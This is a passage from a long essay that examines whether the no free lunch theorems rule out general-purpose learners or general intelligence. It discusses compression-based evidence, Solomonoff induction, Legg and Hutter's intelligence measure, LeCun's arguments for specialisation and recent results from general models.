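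The theorems don't settle whether real fields are like this. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, describes the advantage of one network design over another as highly dependent on the data and the task. That is compatible with the calculation, in which the specialist has a slight advantage. The claim that every problem needs its own model is true only if the advantage is large nearly everywhere.

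The idea that human experts must choose the model also faces a difficulty. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that we can regard an expert who inspects the data, together with the model they then select, as one learner. If the theorems ruled out a single learner for many fields, they would rule out this one too. A defender might answer that experts know things the data don't contain, such as that the pictures are CT scans, but an automatic learner can also receive a description of the problem as part of its input.

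### Whether real problems share structure

In the main reply to the claim, Goldblum and colleagues argue that datasets from unrelated fields tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks favour functions of low complexity. If both are true, one kind of learner can do well in many fields.

They first tested whether the labels in real datasets look random. A network that outputs probabilities can be used to compress labels. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, a technique called arithmetic coding stores that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 takes up 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 takes up 3.3. Recovering the labels also requires the network itself, so its compressed size counts as well. For n inputs X with labels Y and a network p, this gives

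K(Y|X) ≤ Σ log₂(1/p(yᵢ|xᵢ)) + K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c,

where K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels when given the inputs, K(p) is the complexity of the network, and c is a small constant.

Goldblum and colleagues trained simple networks on tables of data from various fields, and image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. For both image sets and most of the tables, the network and the encoded labels together took up much less space than a plain list of the labels. If labels were uniformly random, the chance of saving even 100 bits would be at most 2⁻⁹⁹, so the uniform prior describes the source of these labels very poorly. The datasets are not a random sample, because people tend to publish data in which they expect to find something. But people choose problems for machine learning in much the same way, and the claim is about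 those problems.

The same inequality yields a new no free lunch theorem. If n labels are uniformly random choices from C classes, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier p needs on average at least

log₂ C − [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c] / n

bits per label. Take a million labels of two kinds and a classifier with a complexity of 10,000 bits. With 99.9% probability, no such classifier gets below about 0.99 bits per label, if we ignore c, and coin tossing needs 1 bit. Unlike the averaged version, this result covers the training data too. A classifier much smaller than the dataset cannot even fit random labels, let alone predict new ones. The theorem identifies incompressibility as the obstacle to learning, and real labels mostly lack it.

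Even when labels are compressible, a learner might need a bias towards the right kind of regularity. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by applying convolutional networks to tables of data, some of them about advertisement clicks or airline delays. These networks are designed for images, on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers turned each row of a table into an image with one pixel per feature, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well on new rows.

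A bound based on complexity explains most of this performance. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √([K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of a self-contained description of the trained network. If a network compresses to 8,000 bits after training on a million rows, its test error exceeds its training error by at most 5.3 percentage points, with 95% probability. The experiment refutes the idea that a network designed for one kind of data must fail on another. It doesn't establish that the mismatch costs nothing, which would take a comparison with methods made for tables.

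Two further experiments measured language models' preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i in the sequence using addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for instance, gives a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity increased. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

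GPT-3 could have picked up this preference for simple sequences from its training text. To exclude that explanation, the researchers used untrained copies of the older model GPT-2 with random parameters. Each copy generated a sequence of ten binary symbols, and the researchers measured its complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. The untrained models also produced simple sequences far more often than coin tossing would, and the preference was even stronger in trained models. This doesn't conflict with the averaged version of the theorem, because a model that does well on repetitive sequences does badly on others.

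Repetition is a very narrow kind of simplicity, but *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a broader experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025). They drew random parameters for networks that compute functions of yes-or-no inputs and recorded which functions resulted. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its length under a standard compression method, and how the parameters were drawn made little difference. So a network of this kind starts with something very unlike a uniform prior over target functions.

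A network may fail to learn a function even if the function has low complexity. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't run many short programs because they do a limited amount of computation on each input. They mention failures on simple recursive problems, where a rule applies repeatedly to its own results.

### Choosing among 100 million models

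Even if different problems do call for different models, a program may be able to choose them. Goldblum and colleagues imagine a choice among 100 million models by their errors on 20,000 labelled examples that nobody used for training. One might expect some bad model to look good by luck. For N models and m validation examples, however, with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true error of the chosen model exceeds its validation error by at most

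√([ln N + ln(1/δ)] / 2m).

With N = 100,000,000, m = 20,000 and δ = 0.01, this is √(23.03 / 40,000), or 2.4 percentage points. (Goldblum and colleagues give 3.4 points, which is the result without the 2 in the denominator.) For a single model the formula gives 1.1 points. Examining 100 million candidates instead of one weakens the guarantee by only 1.3 points, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of models.

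The guarantee assumes that later examples come from the same distribution as the validation examples, and is of little use if all the candidates are bad. It also doesn't account for the computation needed to train them, which would be absurdly large for 100 million models. On a smaller scale, automated selection is now routine. For example, *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026) uses AutoGluon, a program that automatically combines models, as a standard baseline.

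Practitioners also tend to choose small models for small datasets and large models for large ones. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one learner could work for both sizes of dataset. They combined GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on the CIFAR datasets, with ViT-B/16, a large one that does better on the much bigger ImageNet dataset. The combined learner averages the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the large one. It did well on both small and large datasets without anyone having to choose a network in advance.

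### Newer evidence

Developments since GPT-2 and GPT-3 have mostly strengthened the case against specialisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that researchers often cited no free lunch theorems as a reason to build specialised learners, but that deep learning then moved away from specialisation. Networks specialised for images, text or tables replaced features that experts designed by hand, and transformers are now replacing those networks for all three kinds of data.

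Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, attributes this to *soft* inductive biases, which favour some functions over others, whereas hard biases exclude some functions. To fit a curve to a few points, for example, a hard bias might allow only straight lines and parabolas, while a soft bias might allow polynomials up to degree 15 but penalise the higher powers more heavily. In Wilson's tests on three problems of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a parabola and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, for every amount of data.

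Soft biases can also replace some knowledge that engineers used to build in. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties, so an engineer might design a network that must give the same answer for every orientation. Wilson reports that a network with only a preference for this symmetry did about as well, and did much better when the symmetry was approximate or absent. A soft bias is still a bias, however. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a flexible learner can always fit its training data, but will predict new data well only if its preferences happen to suit the problem.

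Tables are a harder test for general methods. For years, the best learners for tables were usually gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Their main rivals are now tabular foundation models. Developers pretrain such a model once on a very large number of tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it then predicts the missing labels without further training. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that these models now frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 about how much lenders lose on defaults.

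These models still depend on inductive bias. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that developers pretrained the leading models on 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows, and attributes part of the models' lead to better priors for generating the training tables. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) points out that tabular foundation models are specialised for tables. The results therefore count against the need for a separate model for each problem, but not for each kind of data. Boosted trees weren't specialised for a single problem either, since people used the same method for loans, clicks and flight delays.

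### Occam's razor as a universal bias

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already argued on theoretical grounds for a single bias, Occam's razor, which is the principle of preferring simple explanations. They argue that this preference favours structured problems over random ones without favouring any particular kind of structure, so it could serve in every field of interest.

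To make this precise they use the prior from Solomonoff induction. Imagine feeding a computer with random bits as its program. The prior probability M(x) is the chance that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so strings with short programs are much more probable. After observing x, one predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

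Lattimore and Hutter show that the averaged version fails under a normalised form of this prior. Suppose there are two labels, the training data contain all but a fixed number of the possible inputs, and a learner predicts the label 1 everywhere if every training label is 1. The function that is 1 everywhere has a short program, so its prior probability stays above some fixed value however many inputs there are. Programs for functions that are 1 on all the training data and 0 somewhere else must specify where the exceptions are, and the total probability of these functions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The learner is therefore almost always right when every training label is 1. In all other cases it can do at least as well as chance, so its overall expected error is below 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", because the error may be only slightly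 below 1/2.

They then prove something more useful about a learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with the training data. If the training examples are a small random share of a simple set of inputs, its error on the remaining inputs is at most about

2 × (complexity of the target function in bits) / (number of training examples),

apart from some constants. For a target function of 500 bits and 100,000 training examples, this is 1%. The random choice of examples matters. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. If the training data consist of the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest consistent rule is likely to be "always 0", which is wrong about all the other eight.

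Solomonoff induction has a stronger guarantee for predicting sequences. It amounts to a weighted mixture of all programs that make predictions. If a program has weight w, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it. If the loss on each symbol is log₂(1/p), where p is the predicted probability of that symbol, the mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. A program of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so Solomonoff induction can fall behind it by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence. Solomonoff induction can include all programs because it gives them unequal weights, whereas Schurz's meta-inductive method started with equal weights and so needed a small pool.

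*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends Solomonoff induction as a general account of inductive reasoning. If Rathmanner and Hutter are right, one inductive bias works across all problems, and specialised learners may be convenient but are not necessary.

### Simplicity in which language?

The obvious objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A usual answer is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other through an interpreter. If an interpreter in each direction takes 10,000 bits, an object's complexity differs between the two languages by at most about 10,000 bits. This difference hardly matters for a dataset of a billion bits, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of language.

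But for a dataset of 5,000 bits, the difference could reverse every preference. Sterkenburg points out that, for any given sequence, one can choose two languages that make the ratio between the sequence's prior probabilities under them arbitrarily large. This is a serious weakness, because an inductive bias matters most when data are scarce.

Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same objection to Goldblum and colleagues. They agree that real data have low complexity, but ask what that complexity is relative to and why we should expect this to continue. The first section's example of remainders after division by 19 shows the difficulty. The rules of the form ax + b make up a family of 361 functions, including the natural answer that every number is its own label. The rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also make up a family of 361, including the rival answer that gives 0 the label 9. Learning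 theory favours small families because a rule from a small family that fits the training data will probably fit new data too. But these two families are the same size, so the theory gives no reason to choose the first.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no free lunch argument also applies to the reply that simple rules have worked well in the past. Suppose each of ten people has a taste in oatmeal, given by one of the 256 target functions for the eight bowls. We learn the complete tastes of nine people, and they are identical. There are 256 combinations of ten tastes that agree with what we know, one for each possible taste of the tenth person. If all combinations are equally likely, knowing the nine tastes doesn't help us predict the tenth. In general, with N problems, n inputs and k labels, k^((N−m)n) combinations agree with the first m target functions, and each possible next function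 occurs in k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

Like Wolpert's averaging over priors, this result depends on counting all combinations equally. It implies that past success cannot justify a preference for simplicity without a further assumption. This does not help advocates of specialised models, because their knowledge also comes from past experience. An engineer who builds the physics of a scanner into a network trusts that the scanner will work tomorrow as it did yesterday. Anyone who accepts that inference can hardly reject evidence of shared structure because it relies on induction.

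Ebtekar and colleagues' own solution is to measure simplicity relative to what the learner already has access to, which they call its *information vantage point*. The complete text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. They modify Solomonoff induction so that its programs can consult a store q of all available information, and favour programs that are short given q. If another programming language suits the problem better and the learner has an interpreter for it, the interpreter is in q, so a short program can use it.

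They prove that, for any data x and any rival predictor p,

(loss of the modified method) − (loss of p) ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant,

where I(p : x | q) is the information about x that the code of p contains and the store q does not. A rival with next year's football results in its code can win by a large margin. But no short program can be expected to create such information from what is in the store, so nobody could have written the rival on purpose. Random numbers in the rival's code do not help it either, however long they make it, since they contain no information about the data.

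This answers the objection about languages better than the appeal to the long run does, because the learner's actual situation now determines most of what counts as simple. It guarantees only that no realistic alternative would have been much better, so the predictions may still be inaccurate. It also ignores computing time, so a short program counts as accessible even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

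### What the critics of Solomonoff induction object to

Sterkenburg's main criticism is that no usable method can have the properties that make Solomonoff induction attractive. He draws on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any learner that a computer can run, and build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the learner gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can produce this sequence by running the learner, so the sequence has a perfectly definite pattern, and yet the learner never comes to predict it. Restricting attention to patterns that a program can generate therefore doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias that sometimes fails. (The program for the troublesome sequence contains the learner itself, so a practical learner would not often meet such a sequence by accident.)

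Solomonoff induction escapes the argument only because no computer can run it. Its supporters treat it as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any approximation we can run loses the guarantee of success on all computable patterns. Any prediction method that a computer can run also counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language. This weakens claims like that of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), unless they come with a specified language and a defence of that choice. Sterkenburg suspects that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and questions whether all the mathematics was needed to reach it.

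Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction holds because every program has some positive weight in the mixture. The proof would also work with other weights, including ones that have no obvious connection with simplicity. The weights matter in practice because they affect how large the loss can be, but then one has to argue for particular weights. He thinks such arguments look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias, and that researchers would do better to find out which bias a method has and which data it suits.

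Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their method is not a practical algorithm, and say the evidence that current AI systems resemble it is preliminary. For example, researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs in the hope of reproducing Solomonoff induction. But no amount of this data determines what a network does with inputs it has not seen. If the network generalises well, part of the explanation must be biases it had before training.

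These criticisms undermine the idea of a perfect universal learner, but they don't restore the claim that each problem needs its own model. Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem even limits how much a specialised model can contribute, under idealised assumptions. Suppose the formulas for a scanner's geometry take up 5,000 bits and a general learner does not have them. The formulas can then save at most about 5,000 bits of loss over all the scans together, which is a lot for 50 scans but very little for a million. The advantage disappears if the engineers give the general learner the formulas as well. Building them in can still be worthwhile when computing power is limited, because the learner doesn't have to spend time rediscovering them.

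## The claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence

If every problem needed its own model, no single system could be good at everything. Some researchers therefore cite the no free lunch theorems against the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do whatever cognitive work humans can do. A few go further and say that even humans lack general intelligence.

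The neuroscientist Blake Richards gave a simple version of the argument in a 2022 interview. He reasoned that no learning algorithm can beat all others on all tasks, so each one is either good at some things and bad at others or mediocre at everything. He concluded that an AGI that is good at literally anything is mathematically impossible. But he immediately added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody would want an AI to do, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people care about.

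For those tasks Richards relied on practical experience with large networks, which could apply what they had learned to related tasks but not to arbitrary ones. He pointed to Gato, a DeepMind model trained on games, text and robot control, which in his reading still gained more from training on similar tasks than from training on everything. He expected separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation, and no single system for all of them.

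### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made the more radical claim that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

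Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that the no free lunch theorem means in practice that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it amazing that humans could invent the game at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

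A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single such machine, given the right program, can carry out any procedure that any other can. Hassabis can accept both this result and the no free lunch theorems, because the theorems limit what a learner can infer about unseen inputs, not which procedures a machine can carry out.

However, Hassabis spoke of *learning* anything computable, and a machine that can run every program may still fail to find the right one from examples. More data can solve this problem for finite tasks. Once the training data contain all eight bowls of oatmeal, the learner has no unseen bowls left to predict. But for endless sequences, even unlimited data are not enough. Putnam's argument from the previous section shows that for any learner a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to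 predict. So no single learning program can learn everything computable. Hassabis's claim holds in the weaker sense that, for each computable pattern, a general-purpose machine could run *some* learner that succeeds on it.

LeCun's position is also milder than his slogan. In an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He objects to the word "general", and cites the theorems as showing that no learning system can learn more than a few tasks efficiently.

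None of the three theorems is quite this claim, but a similar one follows from counting. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a prediction algorithm will fail for most possible target functions, however it uses its data. Suppose a learner has to give each of 1,000 unseen inputs one of two labels. It gets at least 600 right for only about one target function in seven billion. But there are 2^1,000 ways to label the inputs, so the learner does at least this well on about 10^291 of them. If the tasks people face are among these, the learner can do well on every one.

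Some people infer from the theorems that worries about AGI are overblown, according to *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post replies that the sequences on which an algorithm does badly may be completely random ones, which nobody wants to predict. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can rule out an intelligence that works at least that well. This refutes the claim that the theorems make capable machines impossible, but not the view of LeCun, who denies that humans are general and expects machines to match them. His view is still no reason to dismiss AGI, since a machine that equals humans in all domains would have the same effects whether or not it is called general.

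### Counting what a brain can represent

LeCun also supports his view with a calculation, the first half of which he presented in a 2019 interview. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off at a given moment, one eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, amounts to a function that assigns "yes" or "no" to every signal. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions.

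The second half of the argument sets an upper limit on how many of these functions a brain could compute. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its neurons. If 32 bits are enough to describe each synapse, 3.2 × 10^15 bits are enough to describe the whole brain. So there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, which together can compute at most that many functions. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of all visual tasks has 301,030. LeCun concludes that humans are extremely specialised.

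The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns what a brain can *represent*, whereas the no free lunch theorems concern how well a learner predicts. A table with eight yes-or-no entries can represent all 256 target functions for the bowls of oatmeal, so a learner that stores its answers in one is completely general by LeCun's count. Under a uniform prior, however, its expected error on unseen bowls is still 1/2. The averaged version of the theorems would apply equally to a brain of unlimited size.

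Every physical machine would fail the same test. A machine fully described by B bits can be set up to compute any yes-or-no function of n fibres only if 2^n is no larger than B. With 3.2 × 10^15 bits, the limit is 51 fibres. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains no more than 10^90 bits of information. Even a computer made from the whole universe would therefore be limited to 298 fibres, far short of a million. Because nothing physical can come close to meeting this standard, it can't be used to tell narrow intelligence from broad intelligence.

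The count also treats all functions as equally important, as the uniform prior does. Almost all of them are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes, and writing one down would take about 10^301,030 bits, so nobody could set such a task. People can describe far fewer tasks. A text of a million words takes roughly 50 million bits, so at most about 2^50,000,000 tasks have a definition of that length. This is far below LeCun's limit for the brain. It doesn't follow that brains can perform all of these tasks, but the count gives no reason to think they can't.

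LeCun knows that the missing functions look random to us. He compares them to heat, which is physicists' name for the energy in molecular motions they don't track, and suggests that the functions may have structure humans can't perceive. This could be true of a few of them. But as the first section showed, almost all long strings have no short description in any given programming language, and the same is true of these functions.

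LeCun has another thought experiment that is more relevant to learning, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but neighbouring points in a scene no longer arrive at neighbouring places in the visual cortex, where most connections are local. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. If he is right, human vision has an inductive bias towards scenes in which nearby points belong together, and it would do badly on scrambled ones. The averaged version implies that some trade-off like this must exist. But outside the thought experiment nearby points do belong together, so the bias helps people and rarely hurts them.

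### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors turned his position into a proposal in February 2026. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. It proposes aiming instead for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Progress would be measured by how fast a system learns new tasks.

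They raise three objections to existing definitions of AGI. If a definition covers every computable task, they consider it infeasible. This is the only objection that relies on a no free lunch theorem. If a definition covers only some tasks, such as those that humans can do or those with economic value, they consider it inconsistent to call it general. This objection is about vocabulary, and one can accept it without changing any expectation about what AI will be able to do. If a definition requires a system to perform tasks rather than learn them, they argue that there is often no practical way to assess it, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

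Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready's paper on search for the statement that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. They then restate the point in terms of energy, saying that a system that directs finite energy towards a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero.

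This argument differs from Wolpert and Macready's theorem, which includes no energy budget. The theorem ignores running time and would hold equally for methods with unlimited computing power. It assumes a finite number of possible problems, whereas the energy argument needs infinitely many. The theorem implies that all methods tie, while the energy argument implies that the specialist wins.

The energy argument also depends on the premise that energy spent on one task does little for the others. Suppose it takes 100 units of energy to learn any one of 1,000 tasks from scratch, and 90 of those units go into skills that all the tasks require, such as understanding instructions. A thousand specialists then need 100,000 units. A generalist learns the common skills once, so it needs only 90 + 1,000 × 10 = 10,090 units to match them all. A specialist with 10,090 units might still do better at its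 one task, but only if the extra energy keeps improving its performance. If the tasks have nothing in common, the generalist also needs 100,000 units. The theorem doesn't determine which case is closer to reality, but the previous section's evidence that real data tend to be simple suggests that real tasks share some structure.

With infinitely many tasks, finite energy would run out even in the first case, because each task needs its own ten units. But a general system can learn each task when somebody needs it, rather than learning them all in advance, and this is how Goldfeder and colleagues want their own adaptable system to work.

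Later in the paper, they return to the theorem to argue that specialised systems outperform general ones. They write that an algorithm does well when it fits the target problem. Wolpert and Macready would agree, but this doesn't favour specialists in general. Averaged over all problems, a specialist performs exactly as well as a generalist, and both perform as well as guessing. Specialists can gain an advantage only if some problems are more likely than others, and then generalists can benefit too.

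In the oatmeal example, suppose everyone's taste depends on at most one of the three features. Then only eight of the 256 target functions remain: all bowls are tasty, no bowls are tasty, or taste follows one of two opposite preferences about temperature, colour or smell. Any two of these functions disagree on at least four of the eight bowls, so a generalist learner that assumes only that the target is one of the eight can identify it after at most five different bowls. A specialist in people who judge by smell needs one bowl to learn which smell they like. The specialist learns faster, but after five bowls neither learner makes mistakes about these people, and the generalist can also predict the tastes of people who judge by colour.

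*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from the averaged version. It argues that there is "no distribution-independent notion" of general learning, so anyone who calls a learner general must have some task distribution in mind. This is correct, but it leaves open how broad that distribution can be.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

One of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject as infeasible comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In each round, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be any computable rule for producing observations and rewards, including one that involves chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.

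Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. As in Solomonoff induction, each additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 10^−30.

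Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, has very low universal intelligence. It plays one fairly complex game very well and can do nothing else. They compare it with a simple agent that keeps a table of the rewards it received after each combination of observation and action. When it sees a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. This agent would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it has higher universal intelligence because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

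Bruce Edmonds objected in 2006 that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't give all environments equal probability. They couldn't have done so, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite list. The probabilities they assign also break the symmetry that the theorem requires. If an environment's rewards follow a simple pattern, a scrambled version of it usually takes a longer program to describe and so counts for less.

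Hibbard replaced Legg and Hutter's environments with finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left, and gave all machines of the same size equal weight. He showed that every agent then has the same measured intelligence, which is the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 1/2.

Hibbard proves this by pairing the machines. For any state and action, each machine that gives a reward of 0 has a partner that gives a reward of 1 there and is identical everywhere else. The agent behaves the same way in both machines until it reaches that state, because its experiences up to then are the same. It therefore collects the 0 in one machine exactly as often as the 1 in the other. The averaged version uses the same reasoning about unseen bowls, and Hibbard applies it to an agent that acts.

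Weighting environments by complexity avoids this result, but it makes the measure depend on a choice of programming language. Hibbard proved that for any environment, some language gives it half of the total possible weight and leaves as little as one likes for all the others. To favour chess, for example, we could let the program "1" stand for chess and require every other useful program to begin with eleven zeros. All other environments together would weigh less than 1/1,000. An agent's score would be half its expected reward at chess, plus almost nothing, and Deep Blue would count as more intelligent than any human.

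Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different language can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable machines when comparing only simple languages, but have no fully satisfactory way to choose the right one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still calls the choice "highly nontrivial". As with Solomonoff induction, the choice of language introduces an inductive bias that needs justification.

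The measure also provides an answer to the energy argument. Hibbard points out that, in any language, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. An agent can therefore score well without spreading its energy over infinitely many tasks, although the finite number may still be far too large for a real machine. Universal intelligence can rank systems even though, as Goldfeder and colleagues rightly say, no real system can do well in all computable environments. A more serious drawback is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers can only approximate the score.

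Legg and Hutter also accept that an intelligent agent will sometimes fail where a stupid one succeeds. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The existence version guarantees that there are such cases for prediction, but they are no objection to a measure based on average success.

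### The case for specialists without the theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues have better arguments than the theorem. Their strongest evidence is *negative transfer*, where training a model on one task makes it worse at another. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the error on some examples. If a parameter needs to be higher for one task and lower for another, the steps partly cancel out and the network ends up with a compromise. The network may also have too few parameters to do both tasks well. Negative transfer is a real drawback of training on many tasks, although Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that such training can also improve performance when the tasks share structure.

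Some large models reduce this conflict by sending each input to a small subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues interpret this as specialisation inside a model that only looks general. They also note that planning is intractable in the worst case, even for some classes of problems that look simple. A system that handles only certain environments and goals can use their structure to avoid the worst cases. These arguments are about the computing resources a system needs, which the no free lunch theorems leave out, and they apply to real machines.

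Their main example of a successful specialised system is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Both the network and its training were designed for that one task, and AlphaFold was far more accurate than earlier methods. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun similarly observes that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, although he reports a hope that more generic ones will follow.

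Goldfeder and colleagues think it highly unlikely that an AI which has to fold both proteins and laundry will fold proteins better than a specialist. Elsewhere they allow an exception if the AI contains specialised parts. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because whenever a general model matches a specialist, a defender can say that it must have specialised internally. Allowing it also means conceding much of what supporters of AGI want, since a single system with many specialised parts could still do everything they hope for. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the human brain itself as "a system of systems".

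Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's "bitter lesson", reported in the previous section, that general methods overtake hand-built ones as computing power grows. They reconcile it with their own argument by distinguishing knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. As computing power increases, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins.

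This distinction is sound, as DeepMind's AlphaZero shows. It was a fairly general learner that produced specialised players. The same program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

The example also shows why the theorems don't support the paper's recommendation. They compare learners, while Goldfeder and colleagues are mostly discussing trained systems. Whether to train a given learner on one game or several depends on the available computing power and how much the games have in common.

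### Generalists and specialists in late 2026

General-purpose models have recently done very well in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematical problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. People use the same model for conversation and programming, which is difficult to reconcile with Richards's expectation that discovery and conversation would need separate systems.

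Software provides similar evidence. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a project with the company Theorem. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This is highly specialised work. Human experts needed 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system, seL4.

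Defenders of specialisation can reply that developers train these models intensively on mathematics and code, so the results partly reflect a focus on those domains. They can also point out that the results include no comparison with a model trained only on mathematics using the same amount of computing power. A specialised model might perform better, or reach the same level with less computing power. The results therefore leave open whether breadth makes a system less capable or less efficient, but they show that a broad system can still excel at very difficult tasks.

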